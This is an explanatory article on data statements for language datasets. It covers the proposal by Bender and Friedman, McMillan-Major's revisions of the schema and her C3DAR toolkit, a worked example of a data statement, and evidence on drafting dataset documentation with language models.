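# Data statements for language datasets: the work of Angelina McMillan-Major with Emily Bender and Batya Friedman

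## What data statements are and why their authors wanted them

A data statement is a structured prose description of a language dataset that explains why someone compiled it, whose language it contains, who labelled it and what its limits are. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Batya Friedman, a specialist in human values and technology design, proposed the practice in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). Both work at the University of Washington. Natural language processing (NLP) is the building of computer systems that process or produce human language. Bender and Friedman call a data statement "a characterization of a dataset that provides context". This context should help developers and users judge how far experimental results carry over to other cases, where they can appropriately use the software, and what biases a system built on the data might have.

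A language dataset is a collection of spoken, written or signed language. It may also include annotations, which are labels that people add, such as the part of speech of each word or whether a tweet is sarcastic. Transcribing a recording also counts as annotation, and people who label or transcribe are called annotators. Curators decide what goes into the dataset by picking documents, choosing search terms or selecting people to interview. Developers then train a system on the dataset, so that it picks up patterns from the examples and applies them to new language. They use further data to test how well it works. A system can be a component with one narrow job, such as parsing English sentences, or a finished product like Amazon's Alexa.

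One of the two sample statements in the 2018 paper describes labels for about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy gathered to study the automatic detection of hate speech. Someone who downloads the dataset sees tweets and labels, and needs the statement to learn that the researchers found the tweets by searching for contentious terms and that about 23% of them were reactions to a single Australian television show. Some of the labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom the only information available is country of residence. Others came from a small group of experts, most of them native speakers of Danish, whom the researchers had recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. A filter trained on this material might do badly on other kinds of hate speech, and a buyer would struggle to guess that from the tweets alone.

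### Where the idea came from, and who did what

In winter 2017 Bender ran a seminar on ethics and NLP and invited Friedman to give a guest lecture. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements Schema* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) traces the project to a conversation the two had over coffee afterwards. They concluded that people trying to reduce the harms of language technology were held back by having so little information about what was in the datasets. Bender and Friedman's paper came out in December 2018.

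Angelina McMillan-Major appears in that paper only in the acknowledgments. She was a doctoral student in linguistics at the same university, and she joined the project to help organise a 2020 workshop where dataset creators tried out the 2018 schema, the fixed list of headings that a data statement fills in. She then co-wrote Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021), *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, and was first author of the journal paper on the schema's revision, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), *Data Statements*. According to a note in the journal paper, all three contributed equally.

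The journal paper appeared online in 2023 and in the journal's March 2024 issue. *Data Statements* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major 2023), the slides of a talk Bender gave in Toronto in July 2023, cites it as a 2023 paper. Between the two publication dates, McMillan-Major finished her dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (McMillan-Major 2023), with Bender as chair of the committee and Friedman as a member. It extended the work from documenting finished datasets to planning new ones with indigenous and deaf communities, and she and Bender built the 2024 version of the schema on it. The original idea and argument came from Bender and Friedman. McMillan-Major helped test and revise data statements, and turned the work towards the communities whose language the datasets contain.

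Data statements draw on value sensitive design, an approach associated with Friedman that treats human values as part of the technical work from the start. Earlier projects had applied it to informed consent in web browsers, for example. Designers alternate between conceptual investigations (whose interests are at stake and what terms like "bias" mean in the project), empirical ones (how people use the technology and what they think of it) and technical ones (building or analysing the technology itself). They are also expected to consider indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as someone whose web page a search engine ranks far down its results. McMillan-Major and colleagues apply the same distinction to documentation. Direct stakeholders write or read it, while indirect stakeholders may never see it but are affected by how others use it.

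In 2018 Bender and Friedman did the conceptual work and part of the technical work, writing statements for two real datasets. They had not studied empirically how a wider range of practitioners would cope, and the 2020 workshop was meant to do that.

Other groups were working on similar ideas at the time. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that list the specifications and tolerances of electronic components. A datasheet is a set of answers to detailed questions about a dataset of any kind. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues describe Bender and Friedman's proposal as a similar one for language data, and suggest that dataset creators include its questions in a datasheet where appropriate.

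### From documentation to less bias

Bender and Friedman take their definition of bias from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A computer system is biased when it discriminates against some people in favour of others both systematically and unfairly. An unfair outcome that happens once, by accident, does not qualify, and neither does a systematic difference that wrongs nobody. (Machine learning researchers also use "bias" for constraints on what an algorithm can learn, with no implication of unfairness. That is a separate matter.) Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished biases by where they come from:

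- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society. Speer found in 2017 that a system for judging the tone of reviews scored Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" kept company with negative words in the text behind the system.
- **Technical bias** comes from design decisions and constraints that look neutral, such as the order in which an algorithm processes data, and turn out unfair in real use.
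- **Emergent bias** appears when people use a system in a setting, or with a population, for which nobody designed it. Tatman, also in 2017, found that speech recognition worked better for speakers who resembled those in the training data.

Bender and Friedman claim that data statements are particularly well suited to pre-existing and emergent bias. They make no such claim for technical bias.

The case for data statements starts from an old finding of sociolinguistics, that no sample of a language is neutral. Pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar vary with age, class, ethnicity, region and first language, and with whether people are talking to friends, strangers, children or machines. Any dataset therefore records certain people in certain circumstances. Bender and colleagues write in the 2021 guide that people who label data also necessarily bring their perspectives to the labels, and through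 the labels into the models. A system trained on the data can thus inherit biases from both the speakers and the annotators, and Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that machine learning can amplify such biases as well as copy them.

Developers could manage some of these problems if they knew what was in their datasets, but in 2018 they mostly did not. Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of NLP conference papers, from 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied. The unnamed language always appeared to be English. Detailed descriptions of the speakers or annotators were very rare. If a paper does not even name its language, a hospital or company is unlikely to be able to find out whether the speakers in the data resemble its own users.

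When this information is written down, a developer or buyer can compare the people in the data with the people who will use the system, and look for better data if the two do not match. An engineer can use it to start investigating a strange failure. Speer could explain the restaurant scores partly because the underlying text was known to be general web text, which one would expect to contain such prejudices. Researchers can also compare data statements across the field to see which language communities have no data. Any system will be at risk of emergent bias with those communities, because its makers cannot have trained or tested it on their language.

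Bender and Friedman drew on a precedent from medicine. Under the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, researchers state who was eligible to take part, so that physicians can judge whether the findings apply to their patients. Published demographic details also let later researchers pool trials to look for health inequities that no single trial was large enough to reveal. Bender and Friedman hoped for much the same from data statements. Part of the benefit is scientific, since researchers who studied only edited American news text should limit their claims about language to that kind of text. Bender and Friedman distinguish this from the ethical benefit, because a system can score well on its test set and still do harm in the world.

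The early steps of the argument are the best supported. It is well established that language varies, and researchers had measured performance gaps between groups of speakers. The last step, that written information reduces bias, had much weaker support in 2018. Speer's diagnosis is a real case, but it predates data statements, so it supports the value of knowing where text came from but leaves open whether this particular format helps. Bender and Friedman call data statements "critical enabling infrastructure" and deny that they solve the whole problem. They compare data statements to accessible technology in the workplace. Without that technology, disabled people are shut out, but even with it they still depend on an employer to hire them.

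The argument also implies a limit on the size of datasets. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and others, recommends budgeting for documentation from the outset and collecting only as much data as that budget allows to be documented thoroughly. Bender and colleagues repeat this advice in the 2023 talk.

### Three imagined futures

NLP researchers expect a proposal to come with an evaluation, but Bender and Friedman argued that nobody could test the effects of data statements in advance because they would emerge only through use. They instead used value scenarios, a technique from value sensitive design in which designers write short stories about a technology in wide use and look for both harms and benefits. They state explicitly that the stories are not predictions.

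In the first story, a university and a hospital in the American Midwest build DiseaseAlert, which scans Twitter for early signs of infectious disease. It works well, and they release it as open source. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it, and the American team helps set it up to scan tweets from Abuja. But it leads doctors to order unnecessary tests and fails to detect local health trends. The developers eventually trace the problem to a third-party component that identifies the language of each tweet. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited US and UK English, so it classed much of Abuja's English as "not English", and the system discarded those tweets at the first step. If every component had come with a data statement, the hospital's IT staff could have spotted the problem before launch and asked for a different or retrained component.

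The example is well chosen because the fault is in a component that neither hospital wrote, and everyone believed they had already adapted the system to local conditions. But the remedy is demanding. The component's makers have to write an honest statement, the American team has to pass it on, and someone in Abuja has to read the statements for all the components and recognize that "edited US and UK text" is a problem.

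The second story takes place in 2022, when data statements have become a normal section of NLP papers. Several national funding bodies pay for a project that compares the existing statements with surveys of the world's spoken languages and produces a precise list of populations without language resources, some of them quite large. The funders then pay for datasets to serve these populations. The benefit comes from combining many statements rather than finding a fault in a particular product, so it depends on nearly everyone writing data statements.

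That makes it tempting to require data statements, and the third story imagines such a requirement. In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, proposes to make data statements mandatory, and two years later it adopts a strict standard. The number of papers from under-represented regions drops abruptly, because conferences reject them without review for missing or inadequate statements. New datasets also become scarcer, since researchers find it easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. The association responds with a mentoring service and considers relaxing the rules. Bender and Friedman conclude that wide voluntary use should come before any standard, and that mentoring should be in place early. A few pages later they nonetheless recommend requiring short statements for academic publication, while warning of this same danger. They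 rely on timing to reconcile the two recommendations.

### From documentation to accountability

The case for accountability varies across the project's works. In 2018 Bender and Friedman based it on due process. In the United States, people whom the government deprives of liberty or property must have the chance to understand and challenge the decision. If an automated system made or supported that decision and nobody can find out what data went into the system, they lose much of their ability to challenge it. A data statement, or something like it, would give a lawyer grounds to argue that the system was trained on data from people quite unlike the client. It would not explain why the system reached its decision in the client's case, so at best it would provide part of the information needed for a challenge.

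Bender and Friedman wanted long statements to be required in system documentation across universities, industry and government. For bodies that do not share their datasets, such as the US National Security Agency, they recommended internal statements, which the law might sometimes require those bodies to hand over. Until then, an internal statement can help the agency's own staff but not the people its systems affect.

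McMillan-Major and colleagues speak mainly of transparency, diagnosis and inclusion. The 2021 guide introduces responsibility and accountability by name. Under Header, which lists a dataset's curators and the statement's authors, Bender and colleagues say this information allocates credit and responsibility for the documents. That responsibility is for having made something, and it does not extend to whoever later built the dataset into a harmful product. Under Glossary, they say that clear definitions of technical terms help affected people, communities and their representatives "to seek accountability for potential harms" from systems that use the dataset. Here they address harm, but claim only that plain definitions make it easier for people to press a complaint. McMillan-Major and Bender keep both passages in the 2024 guide.

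In her 2023 talk, which has "accountability" in its subtitle, Bender explains accountability through questions that documentation would let people ask. A buyer could ask whether a system suits its expected users, a policymaker could ask whether its developers respected people's rights, and a community activist could ask which of the patterns it reproduces harm the community.

Data statements help only if somebody reads them, understands them and can act on them. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that a toolkit is useless if nobody writes documentation with it, and of limited use if the documentation is thin or hard to access. Acting on a statement also depends on things no schema can supply. A procurer who learns that a product doesn't suit the people it would serve needs another product to buy, and an activist with a well-founded complaint needs someone who is obliged to answer it.

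## How to write a data statement

Anyone can write a data statement for a finished dataset, but it is much easier to start before there is any data, because some facts are hard to recover later. It is hard to go back and ask thousands of anonymous posters how old they were, and the team may have forgotten why it picked certain search terms.

Bender and colleagues explain how to write a data statement in their 2021 guide, which sets out the 15 elements of Version 2. The current guide, from 2024, has 17 elements and keeps most of the earlier advice. Both guides explain why each element is included, what to write in it and how to write it well.

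### Before collection

Bender and colleagues recommend deciding at the start which demographic facts to gather and how, and leaving time for an ethics review board to approve the plan. They also suggest using the elements as a checklist while designing the dataset. For example, a team that thinks about Annotator Demographic before hiring anyone can look for annotators who resemble the speakers. If it can't find them, it can at least write labelling guidelines that account for the differences between the two groups.

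In the 2024 guide, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting as much of the statement as possible before collection starts, then revising it often. They expect this to take less time than reconstructing everyone's reasons after publication. They also tell curators to consult communities early about which demographic categories are appropriate, since ethnicity or class categories that work in one country may mean little in another. Bender announced the guide together with templates that a team can fill in.

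The 2021 guide gives 16 general pieces of advice and 47 that apply to particular elements, and the wording of each shows how binding it is. An imperative ("Make use of…") marks something a writer must do, "should" marks strong advice, and "We recommend" marks one good way to proceed among others. McMillan-Major and colleagues set these levels by discussing what most writers could feasibly provide and what readers would need to trace possible sources of bias. Many of the imperatives only tell the writer to consider something, so they are less demanding than they sound.

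### The elements

Writers can draft the elements in any order. The table lists the Version 2 elements, and the last column shows what changed in Version 3.

| Version 2 element | What to write | What a reader learns | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Header | Titles, versions and citations; names of curators and statement authors | Who made the dataset and who described it | Adds each person's role |
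| 2 Executive Summary | 60–100 words on purpose, languages and size | Whether to read on | Same |
| 3 Curation Rationale | Why the dataset exists, which texts are in it and why | How far results might generalise | Same |
| 4 Documentation for Source Datasets | Links to the statements and licences of the datasets it directly builds on | Where reused material came from | Adds a check that the original consent covers reuse |
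| 5 Language Varieties | A standard tag and a description for each variety | Whether the language matches that of the intended users | Same |
| 6 Speaker Demographic | Age, gender, first language and similar facts | Whose language it is | Language User Demographic |
| 7 Annotator Demographic | Similar facts about annotators, plus training | Whose judgement the labels reflect | Adds separate roles and automatic labels |
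| 8 Speech Situation and Text Characteristics | Time, place, medium, audience, genre, topic | Whether the setting resembles the intended use | Linguistic Situation and Text Characteristics |
| 9 Preprocessing and Data Formatting | Each change to the raw data, in order, with tools | How the changes might affect a system | Adds a warning that blurring faces can destroy information in signed language |
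| 10 Capture Quality | Faults in recording, scanning, transcribing or downloading | Which flaws predate the labels | Same |
| 11 Limitations | Problems the team could not fully solve | What to be careful about | Same |
| 12 Metadata | Links to licence, annotation guidelines, quality scores, known errors | Where to find the details | Licence and errors move to the new elements |
| 13 Disclosure and Ethical Review | Funding, consent, pay, ethics review, conflicts of interest | Who may have shaped the data, and on what terms people took part | Adds review by the communities themselves |
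| 14 Other | Anything that fits nowhere else | Unusual features | Now 16 |
| 15 Glossary | Definitions of technical terms | What the rest means | Now 17; adds cultural terms |
| (none) | How the team shares the dataset, with whom and on what terms | Whether they may use it | New: 14 Distribution |
| (none) | Who looks after the dataset, and how to report errors or request removal | Whom to contact, and which version to use | New: 15 Maintenance |

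### Choosing what to say

Much of the work of writing a data statement is clerical, but a few elements take judgement. Under Curation Rationale, the writer explains what task the dataset is for and what the team hoped to get by choosing these texts. If the team filtered a larger collection, the writer names the topics or keywords and gives a reason for each, so that readers can work out what the filter probably missed. The exact filter settings can go under Preprocessing. Bender and colleagues recommend finishing the rationale after the other elements, when it is clearer what the rationale still has to cover.

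Each language variety gets a tag from BCP-47, a standard set of codes, and a description in prose. The tag yue-Hant-HK, for example, stands for Cantonese in traditional characters as used in Hong Kong. The prose can add details the tag can't show, such as that the people who wrote the texts also speak Mandarin. For translated texts, the data statement describes both languages. McMillan-Major and Bender add that people writing data statements should pay attention to what a community would like its language to be called.

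The suggested facts about both speakers and annotators are age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first language, proficiency and the number of people. The writer also notes any disordered speech among the speakers, meaning speech affected by a physical condition, and any relevant training the annotators have had. Annotators include the people who wrote the labelling guidelines. The writer gives dates, because categories change over time, and says whether people described themselves or someone else estimated the details.

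When nobody asked the speakers for their demographic details, Bender and colleagues recommend estimating them from studies of a larger population, such as a survey of the gender identities of Wikipedia editors. They advise against software that guesses gender from names. Such software labels each individual, often with no way to check the label, whereas a survey gives only a rough figure for the group. The survey figure can still be wrong for the dataset, because the editors whose pages are in it may not be typical.

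To protect privacy, writers must report demographics for the dataset as a whole and not attach them to individuals. For small groups, Bender and colleagues recommend giving ranges, since the exact age of one of five speakers from a single village could identify that person.

Synthetic text has no speakers in the ordinary sense, because an algorithm produced it. If a dataset consists entirely of such text, the writer describes the people whose language trained the generator, as far as that information is available. This rule is sensible, but for text from a commercial chatbot the writer will often have to enter "unavailable". The 2024 guide has a similar rule for labels that software produced.

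Writers who lack some of the information can still write a data statement, but they must state explicitly what they do not know. If they leave a blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody asked, nobody kept the answer, or nobody thought it mattered.

Capture Quality and Limitations are easy to mix up. Capture Quality covers what went wrong or got lost when the team turned language use into data, such as a poor microphone or an unreliable download service. Some of these losses matter only for certain uses. For example, a transcript that leaves out hesitations can still be used to find topics, but not to study how people hesitate. Limitations covers any problem that the team could not fully solve, and what users should do about it. Bender and colleagues recommend writing down problems as they arise, along with what the team did to try to solve them.

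They also recommend an interview, in which someone from outside the project turns each element into a question and asks a member of the team. McMillan-Major and colleagues used this method in their 2020 workshop and found that it drew out a useful level of detail. An outsider is likely to ask about things the team takes for granted, like which country "the national news" refers to.

Before publishing, writers must check the draft for words that speakers might find diminishing. They publish the statement with the dataset, in the dataset's languages and a widely used one. Every paper about the dataset should include the summary and a link to the statement, as should the documentation of any system trained on it. Each new version of the dataset should have a new version of the statement. The statement can often be public even if the data has to stay private.

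### An invented example

Suppose a team has collected 10,000 social media posts and had people mark each one as abusive or not. The key elements of the team's data statement might read as follows (all details are invented).

> **Executive Summary.** This dataset contains 10,000 public social media posts, each marked as abusive or not abusive, for training and testing software that flags abuse for human moderators. It has 9,000 posts in US English (en-US) and 1,000 in Nigerian English (en-NG), all from March 2026. Three people labelled each post, and the majority decided. All twelve annotators are American, and none reported knowing Nigerian English. **Curation Rationale.** The team searched for 40 insults from a list of American slang, expecting them to return a high share of abusive posts. It added an equal number of random posts for contrast. The split between countries reflects what the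 search returned, not the number of users in each. Each data instance is one post with its label. **Language Varieties.** The en-US posts are in informal written English from all regions of the United States, including some African American English, in proportions the team did not measure. The en-NG posts are in informal written Nigerian English, mostly from Lagos, and some switch into Nigerian Pidgin (pcm). **Speaker Demographic.** About 7,000 people wrote the posts. Their ages, genders, ethnicities and first languages are unknown. In a 2025 survey of the platform's American users, about 60% were between 18 and 34. The team found no such survey for Nigeria. **Annotator Demographic.** Twelve Americans aged 21 to 45 (self-reported), all with English as their first language, labelled the posts in April 2026. The two authors of the labelling guidelines are also American. **Capture Quality.**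 The download removed emoji, which can turn an insult into a joke. **Limitations.** The labels on Nigerian posts reflect American readers' judgement. Annotators may have mistaken friendly phrases for insults and missed insults they did not recognise. No Nigerian reader has checked the labels.

Now suppose a Nigerian news site is thinking of buying a filter trained on this dataset. The seller advertises an error rate of 6.5%, from a test on posts in the same proportions. About 90% of the site's comments are in Nigerian English and 10% in US English, the reverse of the dataset. If the filter gets 5% of US posts and 20% of Nigerian posts wrong, the overall error rates are:

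- **Original mix:** 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- **Reversed mix:** 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

The same filter would have nearly three times the advertised error on the site. Of these numbers, the data statement supplies only the original 90/10 mix. The site has to work out its own mix, and somebody has to measure the 5% and 20% error rates by testing each variety separately. Those rates can't be worked out from the advertised figure, because a filter would also score 6.5% if it got 6.5% of both varieties wrong, or no US posts and 65% of Nigerian ones.

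The statement also helps the site design the test. Reusing the existing labels would measure how often the filter disagrees with American readers, so the site needs Nigerian readers to label a new sample. That sample should come from the site's own comments, because the team searched for American insults. The 18.5% figure is only a projection, which assumes that the two error rates stay the same on news comments.

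A weaker version of the statement would say that people of "all ages" wrote the posts in "American English" and "Nigerian English". Bender and colleagues single out "all ages" and plain "American English" as faults. "All ages" could mean that the team recorded ages from 13 to 80, or that it never asked. "American English" could mean the standardized variety, a regional one or a mixture. Another fault is to compare the dataset in the summary with one that is well known today, because the summary should still make sense in twenty years. It is also a mistake to link to a long annotation manual without briefly summarizing it, or to rely so heavily on links that the statement is useless once they break.

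### By hand or by machine

Writing a data statement takes time, and people at the 2020 workshop asked whether software could write or process them. McMillan-Major and colleagues prefer to keep the work manual. They believe that a good statement requires thoughtful engagement with the data, and that automation tends to distance authors from their datasets. They also think that statements designed for software would be harder for people to read. They make an exception for BCP-47 tags, which let software find the languages that no dataset covers. In their view, catalogue metadata helps people find a dataset, and they can then read the data statement to understand it. They give reasons for these opinions but did not test them.

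The main argument for automating documentation is the number of datasets. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 500,000 public datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with over 32,000 new ones a month in 2025. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that many developers who publish there lack the capacity for rigorous documentation. Without a machine's draft, many datasets would therefore probably have no documentation.

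Dataset creators also increasingly need to provide machine-readable documentation. Croissant is a standard format for describing machine learning datasets in a file that software can read. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends it with fields for information such as annotators and known biases. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires the extended file with every dataset submission in 2026.

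Arda and colleagues tested how well language models can fill in all 30 Croissant fields from the paper that introduces a dataset. The best of 24 systems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. Most systems did worse on the long descriptive fields than on basic ones such as name and publication date. When people checked an earlier model's drafts, the most common error was an incomplete answer, and only about 10% of the errors were invented facts.

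Newer models will probably score higher, but they can't extract information that the papers don't contain. In the 102 papers that people checked, 28% of the fields had no answer, and only 43% of the papers reported anything about the annotators' demographics. None of the 30 fields covers the demographics of the people whose language is in the dataset. A perfect Croissant file for the invented dataset would record that the annotators were American, but it would have no dedicated field for who wrote the posts. This supports the view that such files complement data statements rather than replace them.

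*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that wrote model cards, which document trained models, from the files published with 48 models. Over half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor. Automated drafting can work well, then, when the facts are already documented. Gan, Das and colleagues had four small models describe 252 datasets from London's open data portal in *Less Is More?* (2026). Adding column headings to the title often made the descriptions worse, and adding sample rows did not improve overall quality. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. In a data statement, faithfulness should take priority because "unknown" is a legitimate answer.

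The worry about distance is harder to test, but one of Arda and colleagues' checks is relevant. Their reference answers came from people correcting drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten papers, the researchers repeated the process with drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The people correcting the drafts had apparently stayed close to whichever one they were given. The trial was small, and some of this may be harmless, since two good descriptions can differ in emphasis. But it suggests that curators who edit a machine's draft will tend to keep its framing and omissions, which is close to what McMillan-Major and colleagues feared.

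On this evidence, curators can reasonably let a model draft the Header, Preprocessing and Metadata from papers, code and project records. They should write the Curation Rationale, the demographics and the Limitations themselves, because they are often the only people who know the answers.

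## How the schema was tested and revised

Much of the advice in the guides came from people who had tried to write a data statement and run into trouble. Before 2020, Bender and Friedman had published statements for two datasets, which was weak evidence that other people could write them for their own data. McMillan-Major and colleagues therefore asked how the schema should change to suit the range of projects in the international NLP community, and how they could help people in very different institutions write data statements and adopt the practice.

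They first collected the experiences of people who used the schema, then compared it with another documentation format. They describe both phases in enough detail for another group to repeat them, and they consider the method one of the paper's contributions.

### The 2020 workshop

The team had planned a workshop at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference but moved it online because of the pandemic. It took place on 11–13 May 2020, in three two-hour Zoom sessions with homework in between. An open invitation through the field's usual channels attracted 38 practitioners from 16 countries, including Argentina, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, though Europe and the United States were overrepresented. Half called themselves senior researchers. Only one, a legal scholar, came from another research community. They brought 29 datasets, including Twitter posts, biomedical data and proverbs. Just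 over half were in varieties of English, and the other languages included Arabic, Basque, Javanese and Yoruba.

The organisers wanted each team to leave with a solid draft data statement for its own dataset, and the whole group to suggest improvements to the schema. The draft gave people a reason to come, and by writing it they tried the schema on data they already knew.

Participants worked in small groups with one or two datasets each. A shared worksheet gave the 2018 explanation of every element, with space for notes, draft text, feedback and advice to future authors. One person wrote the text as the author. Another acted as interviewer, as the guides now recommend. On the first day, the groups began four of the nine elements, which they finished as homework. On the second day, they reviewed one another's drafts and started the other five. On the third day, they reviewed the remaining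 drafts, then split into four larger groups, each with a facilitator, to discuss what advice they would give, what they would change and how people might misuse data statements.

Participants sensibly gave their opinions of the schema only after they had written with it and criticised somebody else's attempt. The interviews complicate the test, though, because an interviewer can make up for a vague instruction by asking a good question. The drafts were therefore probably better than the same people would have produced alone with the 2018 paper. The organisers had no group working without interviewers, so they could not measure how much the interviews helped.

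The team had the drafts, the worksheets and recordings of the closing discussions and daily debriefings to analyze. They chose not to record the small groups because they thought it might feel intrusive, so they had only the notes to show where people had hesitated.

Two members of the team who knew language data well reviewed the worksheets, marking useful tips, strengths and weaknesses. They drew their categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They checked how fully each draft answered the schema's questions, especially where an answer might reveal a source of bias, and noted background material that belonged elsewhere. They paid particular attention to difficulties caused by the schema itself. For example, people with translation datasets had to describe two or more languages, and the 2018 elements were not suited to doing so. This is a reasonable way to find faults,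 but both reviewers belonged to the team developing the schema, and they report no measure of how often they agreed.

### The comparison with datasheets

In the second phase, the team checked the revised schema against datasheets for datasets. They chose datasheets because the format is similarly detailed and came from researchers at a large technology company, who might have thought of things that academics had missed. For each question in a datasheet, they looked for a data statement element that covered it. If none did, they either found a place to add the information or marked the question as out of scope. Some questions were out of scope because they did not concern language data, and others because separate documents, such as ethics board paperwork, would answer them.

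The comparison changed the descriptions of five elements and added no new ones. For example, the Header gained a prompt for a DOI (a permanent identifier), and Metadata gained a link to errors found after publication. There may have been few changes because the workshop had already found most of the gaps, but the team also limited what data statements would cover. McMillan-Major explains in her dissertation that they left out much of what datasheets ask about distribution and maintenance, because those questions concern the future and the team had decided that a published data statement should describe an existing dataset. For the same reason, they set aside workshop comments about how to create datasets, even though participants had suggested using data statements as a planning tool. Version 3 brought back both topics.

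### From nine elements to fifteen

After the workshop, the team added seven elements to the schema and merged two old ones, Speech Situation and Text Characteristics, which raised the total from nine to 15. Participants proposed five of the new elements in discussion: Preprocessing and Data Formatting, Limitations, Metadata, Disclosures and Ethical Review, and Glossary. The team added the other two, the Header and Executive Summary, after reading the drafts. The team also drew the guide's best practices from the workshop. Speaker Demographic and Annotator Demographic have nine best practices each, far more than most elements. Participants from different countries had taught the team that people differ on which personal facts are sensitive, and that support for ethics review varies too.

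In Version 1, Curation Rationale came first, and McMillan-Major and colleagues noticed that writers overloaded it with general information about the dataset because they had nowhere else to introduce it. In Version 2, the Header and Executive Summary introduce the dataset, and Curation Rationale comes third. For this element, the team also moved the explanation of why it matters to the start and added questions to help bring out sources of bias. The problem came largely from the order of the headings, so the original authors might never have found it by rereading their own instructions.

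The Recording Quality element was too narrow. Bender and Friedman had intended it for faults in audiovisual equipment, but participants used it for other technical problems. They described software for correcting scanned text, platforms that supplied data unreliably, and datasets that decayed as linked material disappeared. The team renamed the element Capture Quality and widened it to cover such problems.

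In both cases the team could point to something writers had done, so the reasons for the changes are convincing. It is less clear how well the changes worked, because the team did not report giving Version 2 to a new group to see whether the Curation Rationales improved. That test would have taken fairly little effort.

The choice of participants also limits the answers to both questions. People who volunteer for three days of writing documentation are probably more willing to write it than their colleagues, so the workshop provides little evidence about how to persuade everyone else. Just over half the datasets were in English, so problems specific to other languages were less likely to come up. Nearly all the participants created datasets, so they could judge whether an element was hard to complete. McMillan-Major and colleagues list four other groups with a stake in the documentation: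 developers who reuse data, institutions that choose systems, professionals such as doctors and judges who act on the results, and people who never use a system but are affected by it. Nobody measured whether an institution such as a hospital chose a better system after reading a data statement.

### Learning from indigenous and deaf communities

In her dissertation, McMillan-Major turned to the communities whose language the datasets contain. She began with documents setting out what communities and research bodies expected. These included ethical guidelines, which mostly cover how researchers should behave, and licences, which cover what people may do with a particular dataset. She became interested in licences through one from Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation which argues that simply making its data open would let Māori be "colonised digitally in the modern world".

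McMillan-Major searched through more than 400 documents and selected 30, then added the policies of five language archives. For each of six world regions she wanted five documents, four of them from communities, with at least one guideline, one licence and one document about a signed language. She could not find enough for Asia and the Americas, so she filled the gaps with three international documents on signed languages. Many of the "licences" were descriptions of archive collections that explained how the data was created or what people could use it for. All the documents were public and in English, so the sample misses communities that write their rules in another language, pass them on orally or keep them private.

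McMillan-Major then labelled all 3,355 sentences by the values they reflected. She started from the 18 principles in the International Society of Ethnobiology's code of ethics, which indigenous groups had helped develop. After trying them on half of the 30 documents, she revised the wording and added two labels, one for ownership and permission and one for diversity and representation. About 39% of the sentences matched none of the 20 labels. The most common label, Supporting Community Research, applied to 5.9%.

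To check the coding, Bender independently labelled four documents. McMillan-Major measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes choose the same label by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.37, or 0.31 without the sentences that matched no label. Merging two pairs of labels that they often confused raised it only to 0.41. McMillan-Major attributes the low agreement to the labels, because the ethnobiologists had written their principles to reinforce one another, while she needed categories that did not overlap. For example, it is hard to support a community's research without also collaborating with the community and respecting it.

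Such low agreement makes the rankings uncertain. Supporting Community Research was the most common label but also the least consistently applied. Prior Rights and Responsibilities came second overall, yet Bender never used it in the four documents. Some differences between groups are still worth investigating. Reciprocity was the most common theme in documents written by communities, but only the tenth most common in those from research and government bodies. The signed-language documents emphasized diligence most, including the expectation that researchers know the language they study.

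The resulting toolkit relies more on close reading than on the counts. McMillan-Major identified ten values, including self-determination, reciprocity and privacy, and cited passages for each. Readers may disagree with her interpretations, but they can check them against the documents. The weak agreement matters much more for claims about which values are most common.

### C3DAR

The toolkit is called Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources, or C3DAR. A community and its research partners are meant to start using it after they agree to work together but before they collect any data. To build it, McMillan-Major first rewrote the Version 2 questions to be about a future dataset. She then restored the questions on distribution and maintenance that had been left out in the earlier comparison, and finally revised the result in light of the guidelines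 and licences.

C3DAR has 17 elements and 12 best practices for collaboration. The partners should use the community's preferred language whenever possible and allow time for the community's own ways of making decisions. The community decides whether consent should be individual or collective, and it keeps ownership of its knowledge and data. Several practices cite particular guidelines. One, based on a document from the World Federation of the Deaf, is to explain openly why the team recruited certain community members, since secrecy can create mistrust and harm the people chosen.

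McMillan-Major imagined how this might work when a university archivist and an indigenous community plan to digitise old documents. The archivist assumes that they will publish everything under an open licence. When the partners reach the Distribution element, the community's representatives explain that some material is for members only, so the partners design a system with restricted access. A data statement written afterwards could have recorded the mistake but not prevented it. In another scenario, a deaf developer and a linguist use C3DAR to plan a collection of sign language videos, decide that the privacy risks are too great, and design an app that doesn't need the dataset.

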